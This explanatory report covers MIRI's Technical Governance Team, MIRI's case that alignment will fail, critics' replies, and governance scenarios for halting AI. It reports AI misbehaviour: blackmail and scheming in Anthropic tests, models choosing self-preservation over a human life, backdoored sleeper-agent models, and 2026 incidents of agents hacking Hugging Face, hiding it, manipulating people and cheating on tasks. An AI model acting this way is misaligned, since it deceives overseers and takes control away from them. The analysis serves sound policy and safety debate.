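# Why MIRI's Technical Governance Team works on halting AI: how pessimism about alignment set its priorities

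## What is the Technical Governance Team, and where did it come from?

The Technical Governance Team is a small research group within the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It studies how governments could stop the development of the most capable AI systems, how they could check that other governments had also stopped, and what they would have to build beforehand. For most of its history, MIRI worked on the technical problem of making such systems safe. Its leaders gave that work lower priority after they concluded that nobody was likely to finish it in time, and the team dates from that change. The team's first plans focused more on improving the rules that companies and regulators were already writing than on stopping AI development.

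### Some terms

Alignment is the task of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or humanity intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. MIRI is concerned about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that substantially surpasses humans in all strategically relevant activities. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might pursue them despite human opposition, with people no longer able to stop or correct it. Researchers call this loss of control.

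Technical governance is technical research that helps governments work out which rules on AI are feasible and how to enforce them. For example, if a treaty forbade training AI models above a certain size, a technical governance researcher would ask how an inspector could find out that a data centre had trained one.

The answer usually involves compute, the processing power that developers use to train or run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Training is the long computation in which a developer adjusts a model on large amounts of data until it performs well, and engineers count its size in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. (The similar term FLOPS counts operations per second, and describes the speed of a machine, not the size of a job.)

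The team's central proposal, which it calls a halt, is a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) until it is safe to resume.

### MIRI before the team

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Malo Bourgon, now the chief executive, wrote in MIRI's January 2024 strategy update that the founders wanted smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible. That is nearly the opposite of MIRI's aim today. The founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky dropped that assumption after looking into what he then called the Friendly AI problem, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003.

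MIRI was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013. In response to its June 2024 newsletter (MIRI, 2024), a reader asked whether it should change its name again, since it now wanted an indefinite ban on machine intelligence research. From about 2006 to 2012, its staff mostly tried to build communities of people interested in existential risk and clear reasoning. From 2013 they concentrated on "agent foundations", a mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would think and act. One paper from the alignment years dealt with corrigibility, which means designing an AI that lets its makers shut it down and doesn't try to make them do so.

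In 2017 MIRI began a more engineering-heavy research push and, as a matter of policy, left most of the work unpublished. The researchers hoped to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that developers use to train today's neural networks. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort. He could not tell whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong. He also thought that the field was working to a deadline and that his own group was moving too slowly to meet it.

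MIRI's leaders were already pessimistic about most other alignment proposals before their own largely private research programme failed, and they wrote that their disappointment with it had not made the alternatives look any better to them. They therefore judged the field separately from their own programme, whose failure is weak evidence about other people's work.

MIRI scaled back its alignment research from late 2020 but did not immediately turn to governments. In 2021 and 2022, its senior people looked for better plans, talked to others in the field and wrote up their bleak views. MIRI's job advertisement *Technical Governance Team Manager* dates the shift towards communication and governance to the summer of 2023.

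### The strategy of January 2024

Bourgon explained the change publicly in January 2024. He had recently moved from chief operating officer to chief executive, while Soares became president (Stewart, 2024, *April 2024 Newsletter*).

Bourgon set out three priorities, with policy first. MIRI would try to raise the chance that the major governments agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better and can keep them out of malicious or careless hands. The second priority was communications, which meant telling a broad audience candidly how MIRI sees the situation, largely to support the policy goal. Research came third. It still included alignment, though MIRI had less hope for it, as well as research to support the policy and communications work, which is where the Technical Governance Team fits.

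Bourgon gave two reasons. MIRI thought it very unlikely that the alignment field would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. The public and politicians had also become much more willing to discuss the danger since the release of ChatGPT. Yudkowsky had called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and his article got the most traffic on the magazine's site for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

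Pessimism about alignment explains why MIRI gave up its old plan. It does not by itself explain the new one, because MIRI had been pessimistic for years without making policy its priority. Bourgon said the difficulties of getting and enforcing an international agreement were so obvious that MIRI had, until recently, put more hope in some technical way out. MIRI then changed its mind about which was more likely to work. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts still seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to.

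The premise about alignment mattered a good deal to at least some of the people involved. In the discussion under a copy of MIRI's update, a commenter who referred to the institute as "we" wrote that they would be much less keen on government intervention without that premise.

Bourgon also had a fallback. If governments were unwilling to impose a moratorium, MIRI would press them to build the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, in case they later decided to. He called this an "off switch". The team has since adopted the term, defining an Off Switch as the technical, legal and institutional capacity to order and enforce a halt. It would consist of laws, inspectors and records of who owns which chips, unlike the button on a machine that the corrigibility researchers had worried about.

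### Founding, staff and leadership

Lisa Thiergart founded the team in February 2024, according to MIRI's page about its members. She had joined MIRI as research manager the previous summer, and she did not entirely agree with the new strategy. She wrote in a footnote to the January update that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term and that MIRI should keep a substantial focus on it. She wanted technical work that could support regulation, such as safety standards, and arguments that would persuade government science advisers and decision makers at AI companies. She expected more from influencing the companies and building a scientific consensus than from regulation over the next one to three years.

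The team's first programme looks a lot like that footnote. In April 2024 Stewart named two members, Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and set a target of five to eight people by the end of the year. The team would examine the limits of Responsible Scaling Policies, the voluntary documents in which AI companies say what safeguards they will adopt as their models grow more capable, and look for amendments or alternatives. It would also answer consultations from bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the European Union and the United Nations. Little of this work required a halt to AI development, though MIRI already wanted one.

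An early version of MIRI's *Technical Governance Team* page is just as broad. It lists four goals: international coordination, security standards for AI developers, the ability to shut down dangerous development if there is broad international agreement, and better regulation at home and abroad. MIRI's *Research* page now gives a narrower description, in which MIRI focuses on attempting to halt the development of increasingly general AI models and the team explores the technical questions that bear on that. The May 2025 research agenda, which favours building an Off Switch and then halting, falls between the two.

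Thiergart left at about that time. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Lisa Thiergart* profile, she spent two years at MIRI, then went to the Institute for Security and Technology to direct a task force on SL5, a very high security standard for AI laboratories. When MIRI published the post announcing the agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the team was also looking for a leader. In a copy of the advertisement, *Manager (Technical Governance Team)*, MIRI sought a candidate willing to work toward its goals, which it stated as follows: "the world needs to build an Off Switch for AI". The duties still included writing about the limitations of existing AI policies and designing better ones. But candidates now had to agree with the main conclusion, so the team's later output is poor evidence that independent researchers with no prior view would favor a halt.

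No successor to Thiergart appears on MIRI's *Team* page as it stood in May 2026. The page lists four technical governance researchers:

- Peter Barnett trained as a physicist and joined MIRI in December 2022 to work on technical alignment.
- Aaron Scher did independent alignment research before he joined the team in July 2024. He specialises in verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it.
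- David Abecassis designed video games, among them *Teamfight Tactics*, and then studied competition between the United States and China under Thiergart's supervision.
- Naci Cankaya is the fourth.

Brian Abeyta is listed only as a researcher on that page, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the team's draft treaty, names him as a member alongside Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. Counting him, the team has about five people, the low end of what MIRI had hoped to reach by the end of 2024.

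### The 2026 fellowship

In *Announcing*, Brewer and Barnett (2025) offered an eight-week research fellowship in 2026. One of its main purposes was to find full-time hires for the team. The fellowship paid $1,200 a week and was remote except for an opening week in Berkeley. Replying to a prospective applicant under *Announcing* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the organisers said they were aiming for five to twenty fellows, depending on the strength of the applications, and might split them into smaller groups.

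The eight sample projects show how far the team's interests had moved since April 2024. None was about improving a company's safety policy. Four were about detecting or controlling what AI chips are doing or how many of them factories produce. Others dealt with the US president's legal powers to halt AI development, steps that might help nations that distrust each other cooperate on a halt before they can verify one, and incidents that might shift opinion toward stronger rules.

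### Money and legal limits

MIRI has not published a separate budget for the team. In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) projected spending about $8 million in 2026, including $2.3 million on research and $3.2 million on outreach. The research figure covers most of the governance work and presumably what remains of the alignment work, so the team is unlikely to cost much more than $2.3 million.

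MIRI did not know whether the people who had paid for alignment research would also pay for governance work. In 2020, it spent slightly more than $7.4 million and received $4.38 million from a single grantmaker, Open Philanthropy. After that it held no fundraiser until the end of 2025. That fundraiser brought in $3.4 million against a target of $6 million, including a $1.6 million matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). More than half of the roughly 350 donors were new. Then an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. MIRI did not say how much would go to the team, only that it could now hire and plan with more confidence.

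MIRI's legal status also limits how it may spend the money. It is a 501(c)(3) organisation, the usual form of tax-exempt charity in the United States, so it may devote only a limited part of its activity to lobbying (trying to influence legislation) and may not take part in election campaigns. Much of the team's work consists of publishing research and answering agencies' calls for comments on proposed regulations, neither of which counts as lobbying. Bourgon said in the January 2024 update that this status somewhat restricts MIRI's policy work, and that MIRI works closely with organisations that are freer to advocate.

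### Main outputs, 2024 to 2026

Most of the dates from 2025 onwards follow MIRI's index of the team's posts.

- 2024: comments to NIST, the US AI Safety Institute and the Bureau of Industry and Security
- 2024: *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*
- April 2025: *Refining MAIM*, on deterrence between states
- May 2025: the research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*
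- 7 November 2025: comment on the Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act
- 18 November 2025: the draft international agreement
- December 2025: *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*
- April 2026: *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*
- May 2026: *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*
- June 2026: six papers for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, announced in the newsletter MIRI's *Announcing* (2026)
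- July 2026: *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*
- August 2026: *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*
- September 2026: *Compute Verification FAQs*
- Autumn 2026: a statement by Scher, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed for MIRI

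## How hard does MIRI think alignment is, and why?

MIRI thinks that nobody could align a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods, and that companies will probably build one before anyone finds better ones. People usually call this view pessimism about alignment, but the phrase covers at least three claims, and many researchers accept one and reject another.

### Three claims

MIRI's mildest claim is that alignment is technically hard. In *The Problem*, an essay that Rob Bensinger wrote with Mitchell Howe and that Yudkowsky and Soares reviewed, MIRI says it expects that there are ways in principle to build AI without the defects of present systems. But it says that finding them could easily take several generations of researchers.

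MIRI also thinks there is too little time. In the same essay, it said that it could not comfortably rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and that it would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. Several generations of research do not fit into that period, so MIRI rates the odds of aligning a superintelligence built in the next decade as "extraordinarily low". Yudkowsky was blunter in a post of 1 April 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke. He opened by calling it obvious that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard", as quoted in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025).

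MIRI doubts that money would speed up alignment research enough. A crash programme would need people who can tell a sound proposal from a lethal one, and MIRI thinks there are too few of them and too many people with strong reasons to oversell their own ideas. It cites OpenAI, which set up a team to align superintelligence in July 2023, admitted that current techniques would not scale that far, and disbanded the team ten months later after a wave of resignations. MIRI also rejects the plan of having AI systems do the alignment research. It relies on a 2024 paper by Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett, *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training Powerful AI*, about the hazards of giving such complex work to unaligned AI. Barnett is now a researcher on the governance team, so at least one member has published an argument for the pessimism behind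 its work.

The third claim is that a superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) calls human extinction "the expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like the field's current understanding. MIRI does not think the main cause is careless companies racing each other. In a September 2025 blog post, MIRI imagined a single international project under tight controls, with all other frontier development banned, and still thought that everyone dying was by far the most likely result.

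MIRI's conclusion depends on three claims, which are that alignment is hard, that the solution will come too late, and that people will be unable to contain a misaligned system or survive its mistakes. Somebody could accept the first two and reject the third, or accept the third but expect new methods to arrive in time.

### The published estimates

MIRI's people have given numbers in answer to different questions, and newspapers often quote the numbers without the questions. MIRI wrote that its research leadership would put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond soon and aggressively. In September 2026, Soares wrote in the online magazine *Zeteo*, without giving a figure, that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything remotely like current techniques, everyone will most likely die.

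Nate Soares did give an estimate on a podcast in October 2026, when Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, asked whether he saw more than a 50% chance that humans won't be around in ten years. Soares answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point", according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. He added that he does not think the outcome is inevitable.

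Researchers outside MIRI have answered similar questions. L.A. Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic. Mint repeats a ten-year estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern neural network research. *The Problem* includes a range that Jan Leike gave while he led OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team.

| Speaker | Date | Question | Answer |
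|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leadership | In *The Problem* | Extinction, if governments do not respond aggressively in the near term | Upward of 90% |
| Nate Soares | September 2026 | Everyone dies, if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with roughly current techniques | "The most likely outcome" |
| Nate Soares | October 2026 | Humans are gone within ten years | More than 50% |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | More than 10% |
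| Geoffrey Hinton | Reported in autumn 2026 | AI kills everyone within ten years | Around 10% |
| Jan Leike | August 2023 | Extinction-level catastrophe from superintelligence | Between 10% and 90% |

A ten-year figure depends on views about timing and politics as well as alignment. It is roughly the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence within the decade, multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. If the second number is 90%, the first has to be only about 56% for the product to reach 50%. A person who agreed with Soares about alignment but expected governments to step in, or progress to stall, would give a much lower answer to Thompson's question. So the gap between Soares's and Hinton's figures doesn't measure how much they disagree about the difficulty of alignment. Hinton's own numbers have also varied. *The Problem* quotes him giving 10% over twenty years as a reasonable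 number to tell governments, and saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was above 50%.

In *Zeteo*, Soares said that the view that rushing carries at least a 10% chance of extinction had become mainstream among AI researchers, and he called it a slightly weaker version of his own. The difference is larger than that, because someone whose estimate is close to 10% thinks humanity will probably survive.

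MIRI's staff do not all express the same view either. The 90% figure is the research leadership's. *The Problem* attributes a less specific view to MIRI's research scientists, that smarter-than-human AI this decade would bring "an unprecedented catastrophe". Thiergart's published disagreement in January 2024 was about strategy.

### Training selects behaviour

*The Problem* makes an argument close to the one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's September 2025 book, although MIRI prepared the essay independently. According to a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the book's three parts make the basic case, tell a story about how disaster might happen, and discuss what to do.

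Both texts start from how developers make AI systems. Developers run a neural network, score its outputs, and adjust its internal numbers so that later outputs score better, rather than writing a goal into it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to make a chatbot polite and helpful, the score is a prediction of how human raters would judge the answer. The score depends on the output, and many different internal motives could produce the same output.

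MIRI compares this to training a tiger not to eat you. The tiger learns that certain actions bring the whip, but it does not come to share your wish to stay alive. If you forget to feed it, its hunger may outweigh the lesson.

The best evidence against this is that language models have become steadily easier to direct. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) point out that models became much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and patched it, without any grand solution to alignment. (Matthew Barnett is not MIRI's Peter Barnett. He and his co-authors founded the AI company Mechanize, and they begin by acknowledging that critics say its work will destroy the world.) They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote about alignment long before language models, never predicted that systems this capable would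 be so easy to make friendly.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer, in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about what is going on inside it, because its developers trained it until it said friendly things. Many goals could lead a system to play a nice character, and most of them would turn out badly if a far more powerful system pursued them to the limit.

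Barnett and colleagues reply that you could say the same about anyone. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be trying to poison the office, but nobody takes that idea seriously without specific evidence. This is a fair objection to treating good behaviour as worthless evidence. But we trust the coworker partly because we know that coworkers have human brains and upbringings and hardly ever poison anyone. The dispute is over whether we know anything comparable about a neural network's motives. The growing compliance of language models should make a reader more optimistic about systems roughly as capable as today's, but it is weaker evidence about systems in very different situations.

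### Learned goals can come apart from the training target

MIRI splits alignment into outer alignment, which is choosing the right goal, and inner alignment, which is getting any chosen goal into the system at all. MIRI regards inner alignment as the more basic difficulty. It thinks developers are nowhere near being able to give a system a chosen goal, even one the system would pursue too literally, which is the failure people worry about.

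Its example is the human diet. Natural selection "trained" humans only to pass on their genes, but they did not end up with that as their goal. They ended up with, among other things, a taste for sweet and fatty food, which led them to good nutrition as long as such food was scarce. When people invented junk food, the same taste began to damage their health. Nobody could see the gap between what humans wanted and what natural selection had trained them for until conditions changed. A superintelligence would be able to change its own conditions more than any human has, so MIRI expects the gap between its goals and its training target to become very large.

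Barnett and colleagues dispute the comparison between natural selection and gradient descent. Natural selection can only change genes, which hold very little of the information in an adult brain and nothing of what a person learns in a lifetime. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter in the network directly. They think it is more like a child learning than a species evolving, and children tend to pick up what they are taught. For example, you can predict quite reliably that a person raised in a culture where everyone regards lending at interest as immoral will think so too.

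MIRI had conceded part of this in *The Problem*, which says that deep learning is much less random than natural selection. It maintains that the two are alike in the way that matters, because both find simple solutions that just about work and then build on them.

The diet example shows that a trained goal can drift away from its target, but not how often this happens. An estimate above 90% requires it to happen nearly always, and badly. The example of the child doesn't straightforwardly support the other side either, because a child is born with a brain that evolution has already equipped for learning human morals. Neither analogy settles how a neural network generalises. Experiments on how trained networks behave in unfamiliar conditions would be more direct evidence, but Barnett and colleagues complain that the book's main chapter on misalignment cites effectively none.

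### Capable agents resist correction

MIRI argues that a system with somewhat wrong goals would resist being fixed, which makes those errors more serious than they would be if people could correct them. Its example is Stockfish, the leading chess program, which has a fixed aim but no fixed plan. If an opponent blocks one line of attack, Stockfish finds another, and it keeps playing to win whatever the opponent does. MIRI thinks that any system able to finish long, complicated projects in the real world needs the same persistence, because events there keep disrupting plans. Such a system would treat a person who tries to switch it off or change its goal as another obstacle. It would do so even without a fear of death, because almost any goal is more likely to be achieved if the system keeps running with that goal intact.

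But nobody has ever had trouble switching Stockfish off, because it only searches chess positions and can't plan around being switched off. The argument therefore depends on a system planning about the real world, including its operators, and persisting when they get in its way. Barnett and colleagues think experience counts against that. Millions of people use AI every day in situations absent from its training data, and developers keep giving it new tools, yet people rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill anyone.

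In their online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of Claude Opus 4 blackmailing and scheming, and of several models choosing to let a person die to preserve themselves in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed. *The Problem* adds Anthropic's January 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment, in which a model hid secret instructions during its evaluations. MIRI warns that the first systems to attempt this sort of deception do it badly, which tempts observers to dismiss all such deception as harmless.

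Barnett and colleagues say that such behaviour is rare and distinctly human, and so more consistent with "human drives" than with the alien ones the book predicts. They may well be right about where the behaviour comes from, but human drives could still be dangerous. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of their essay pointed out that a human who became superintelligent could also cause a disaster, since people have selfish and conflicting preferences.

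MIRI also has to explain how a system that resists correction would end up killing everybody, and it describes three ways this might happen. The system might use up the resources that people live on. It might remove people as rivals, if only because they could build a second superintelligence with different goals. Or it might expand its machinery so fast that the waste heat and pollution made the planet uninhabitable, without anyone intending it.

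To judge whether the AI could win, MIRI asks readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people do. Each week would give them about two hundred years of thinking. MIRI admits that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to find ways around most of the delay. Gioino reports that Soares compares his confidence to predicting the result of a chess game against Magnus Carlsen. He is sure Carlsen would win, but less sure which piece would deliver checkmate.

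Some economists' reasoning suggests that a superintelligence would keep people around to trade with, because even a party that is better at everything gains from trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that this argument fails once the stronger party gains more by taking over, and gives the example of horses, which people stopped keeping after the car arrived. Zack Korman, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, doubts that a takeover would succeed. In Shapira's October 2026 debate, *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, he said that humanity could "trivially" defeat a country of Einsteins in a data centre.

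### The first critical failure allows no second attempt

Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting it fail and fixing it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this method won't work for superintelligence, because engineers can only test their ideas on AIs that are too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to their goals. The ideas then have to work on the first try once an AI is strong enough to do both.

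MIRI argues that testing an AI where it has no real chance of taking over can't show what it would do if it had one. It compares this to deciding whether to give a person great power. Giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching wouldn't tell you whether they would abuse real power, because even fairly dim people can work out that they should behave well until they have a real opportunity.

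Barnett and colleagues deny that a sharp line separates before and after. They note that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. They expect AI to be in a similar position for a long time, able to resist control in some circumstances but not in others, while people see what goes wrong and correct it. Korman argued similarly in his debate that bad things can happen short of extinction, and that people would then have a chance to stop.

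The book's appendix anticipates the point with an analogy. If you try to enslave young dragons, it hardly matters how quickly they grow up, because they will roast you once they are mature. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons do not exist, so we know nothing about how the speed of their growth affects safety.

This premise depends on whether the lessons people learn from failures in a weaker AI system still hold for a fully powerful one. If capabilities rise slowly, people have more failures to study, but that helps little if they correct only the obvious ones and are left with a system that has learned to wait until it is more powerful before misbehaving. Of the four premises, this one matters most for policy, because without it ordinary trial and error might be enough. It is also the hardest to test in advance.

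### Could evidence count against the case?

Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares have a theory about future superintelligence that makes no testable predictions about earlier systems. When new evidence seems to contradict the theory, they say, Yudkowsky and Soares claim it was always compatible with that evidence. Barnett and colleagues compare this method to theology. Clara Collier makes a related complaint in *More Was Possible*, published in *Asterisk* magazine. She says that roughly two-thirds of Yudkowsky and Soares's book repeats a story that they and others told online mostly between 2005 and 2008, although a good deal has happened since.

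The charge is partly at odds with the rest of the essay. Barnett and colleagues also say that the theory would most naturally predict AIs caught plotting murder, and that the behaviour listed in the appendix is evidence against alien drives. If so, evidence can count for or against the theory, and they think it has so far counted against it. The remaining complaint is that the theory's defenders treat a model's bad behaviour as support for the theory but call its good behaviour a noisy source. That asymmetry is a weakness, and a published list of observations that would lower the 90% would answer it better than another analogy.

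Another commenter on the forum defended arguments from structure, saying that if there are good reasons to expect a behaviour only in very capable systems, its absence from weaker ones does little to refute them. This is true, and it limits how confident anyone can be in either direction. An argument that can't be tested on present systems might justify serious concern, but it's harder to see how it could justify a probability above 90%.

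### What the events of 2026 added

The strongest test so far came in July 2026, after the book and most of its reviews had been published, when about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In many cases, the agents tried to hide what they had done.

Two months later, on the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reviewed the year in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They trace the trouble to May, when agents began to break loose inside OpenAI and soon reached the internet. They also describe a similar incident at Anthropic, in which agents manipulated people, and swarms of agents that coordinated over the summer to cheat on tasks, acquire resources and internet access, and investigate their own mortality. They say these swarms had appointed leaders and members who sacrificed themselves for the group. Gioino reports that Soares found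 the Hugging Face attack encouraging because the public had now seen some of what he warns about, apparently without permanent harm.

Some of this fits MIRI's predictions. The agents grabbed resources and hid what they were doing, much as *The Problem* said persistent, goal-directed systems would, despite training meant to make them compliant. After July, it is harder to say that such behaviour appears only in contrived tests. The events give less support to the idea that the agents' underlying goals are alien. Barnett and colleagues call cheating on a task reward hacking, and had already named it among the most plausible future risks. They could fairly describe the agents' leaders and self-sacrifice as more behaviour copied from humans.

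Less pessimistic people were alarmed too. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes an OpenAI researcher known as Roon as seeming "spooked". The L.A. Times recounts that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned publicly that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that this was correct and gave his figure of more than 10%, a floor far below Soares's.

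Korman sees the break-ins as the kind of failure that lets people learn and fight back. Soares agrees that they were useful in that way, but he expects such warnings to stop because, in MIRI's view, a system capable enough to win would give no sign of trouble until it could win.

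## Why did the team choose a halt over gradual regulation?

If a dangerous AI would give no sign of trouble until it could win, a government that waits for trouble will act too late. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher make this point in MIRI's May 2025 research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, writing that if governments stop AI development too late, "humanity loses". They compare four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and conclude that only one avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. They speak for the Technical Governance Team, not for MIRI as a whole.

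The usual alternative to a halt is gradual regulation, which lets frontier development continue under conditions such as reporting, testing, security standards or audits. Of Barnett and Scher's four scenarios, Light-Touch is the closest to gradual regulation, and they consider it "extremely unsafe".

### The four scenarios

In Off Switch and Halt, countries first build the means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere in the world, and later use them. Barnett and Scher admit that there isn't enough political will for a halt today, so they mainly ask humanity to "preserve the option to halt". A legitimate authority, such as the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states, could then order a halt and keep it in force, perhaps for decades, until researchers had good reason to think they could continue without catastrophe. MIRI's agenda mostly leaves open how development would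 restart, though it mentions a single international project like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as one possibility.

In the US National Project, the US government takes charge of AI development and tries to reach superintelligence before China or anyone else. Barnett and Scher based this scenario on the writings of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. One route would be to automate AI research, so that each generation of AI helps to build the next. The government would then use the superintelligence to gain a large enough military or economic lead to shut down every rival project. For this to work, the project would have to stay ahead, keep out thieves and saboteurs, avoid a war and remain in control of its own AI. Barnett and Scher write that the AI would be aligned only "miraculously".

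MIRI's *Summary* of the agenda, an informal post from April 2026, adds that winning the race wouldn't help, because even if the United States beat every other country and used superintelligence to dominate them, the AI systems would immediately or eventually end up with the power.

Light-Touch is roughly the present situation, in which companies decide what to build and governments intervene a little. In Threat of Sabotage, the great powers keep each other's AI weak by threatening to attack any project that goes too far.

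Barnett and Scher rate each scenario on four risks, including misuse and lock-in. Misuse means people use AI to cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon. Lock-in means harmful conditions that nobody can later undo, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
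| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments, which they say follow mainly from their general descriptions of the scenarios. The halt is best or joint best in every column, so a reader who accepts the ratings doesn't have to decide whether war is worse than misuse. The halt would still rate better than Light-Touch without the first column, so it seems you could prefer a halt without worrying about alignment at all.

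I don't think the table supports that much. The top row describes a world that has already managed to cooperate, while the Light-Touch row describes what happens if nobody does anything special. A government choosing a policy also has to consider how likely that policy is to succeed, which the table doesn't rate.

The ratings also leave out the disadvantages of a halt. Barnett and Scher mention that the benefits of AI would arrive more slowly, and MIRI wrote in its 2024 strategy update that it expected "unprecedented levels of prosperity" if humanity gets through the transition to smarter-than-human AI safely. Without the risk of losing control, a moratorium lasting decades would delay much of that prosperity just to keep AI away from terrorists. A "High" rating also covers very different amounts of harm, since MIRI expects a loss of control to kill everyone, while a war between great powers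 would probably leave survivors.

### Why they think Light-Touch can't last

Barnett and Scher list "untenable" among the disadvantages of Light-Touch. They find it difficult to imagine governments leaving AI companies alone once the companies' products can help design new weapons or upset the balance of power.

This forecast about governments may well be right, but it doesn't show that a halt should come next. A government could instead step in with compulsory licences and inspections. None of the four scenarios describes a strict national regulator that doesn't build superintelligence itself or stop everyone else from building it. Barnett and Scher expect reality to be some mixture of their scenarios, but they don't rate any mixtures.

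They also think Light-Touch is dangerous for as long as it lasts. They expect companies to develop advanced AI before their security can keep out a foreign state. Adversaries would then steal the models, and American companies would be racing against their own technology. Companies would also probably release very capable models openly, so anyone could download one and ask it for help with a biological weapon. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed investing heavily in defensive technology to counter such threats. Barnett and Scher doubt this would be enough, because biological weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against.

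Stricter rules could deal with some of this. A government could forbid the open release of dangerous models. It could also require better security against theft, and Barnett and Scher think it plausibly will. A rule against loss of control is harder to write if nobody knows what a safe superintelligence would look like. In April 2026 MIRI called this the most important objection to Light-Touch, which it thinks does nothing about the risk of losing control.

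### Deterrence by sabotage

Threat of Sabotage resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine under which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. If China saw the United States approaching superintelligence, it could threaten a cyberattack on the project, or in an extreme case destroy the data centre. The United States could do the same to China, and neither would have to trust the other or sign an agreement.

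The team published its analysis, *Refining MAIM: Identifying Changes Required to Meet Conditions for Deterrence*, on 11 April 2025, a month before the agenda, according to MIRI's index of posts. Judging by the title, the team thought the scheme needed changes before it could deter anyone.

In MIRI's agenda, Barnett and Scher explain that those conditions would require each country to see what its rival was doing, and be able to stop it, in less time than the rival needed to gain a decisive advantage. That is possible today because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide, but it might not be if training needed fewer chips. Security at the AI projects would also have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign spies and saboteurs.

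Even if deterrence worked, a country could misjudge a rival's project and start a war. Countries that had stopped racing for military advantage might still build advanced AI to make money, and MIRI warns in the April 2026 post that some of those systems could be capable enough to escape control. The writers suggest agreements to allow monitoring or limit infrastructure might help, and cite the START nuclear treaties and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as precedents. But two countries that inspect each other's data centres and can stop dangerous projects have already built much of an Off Switch, and Barnett and Scher say the scheme may need so much coordination between countries that it eventually looks similar to one.

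### The argument, step by step

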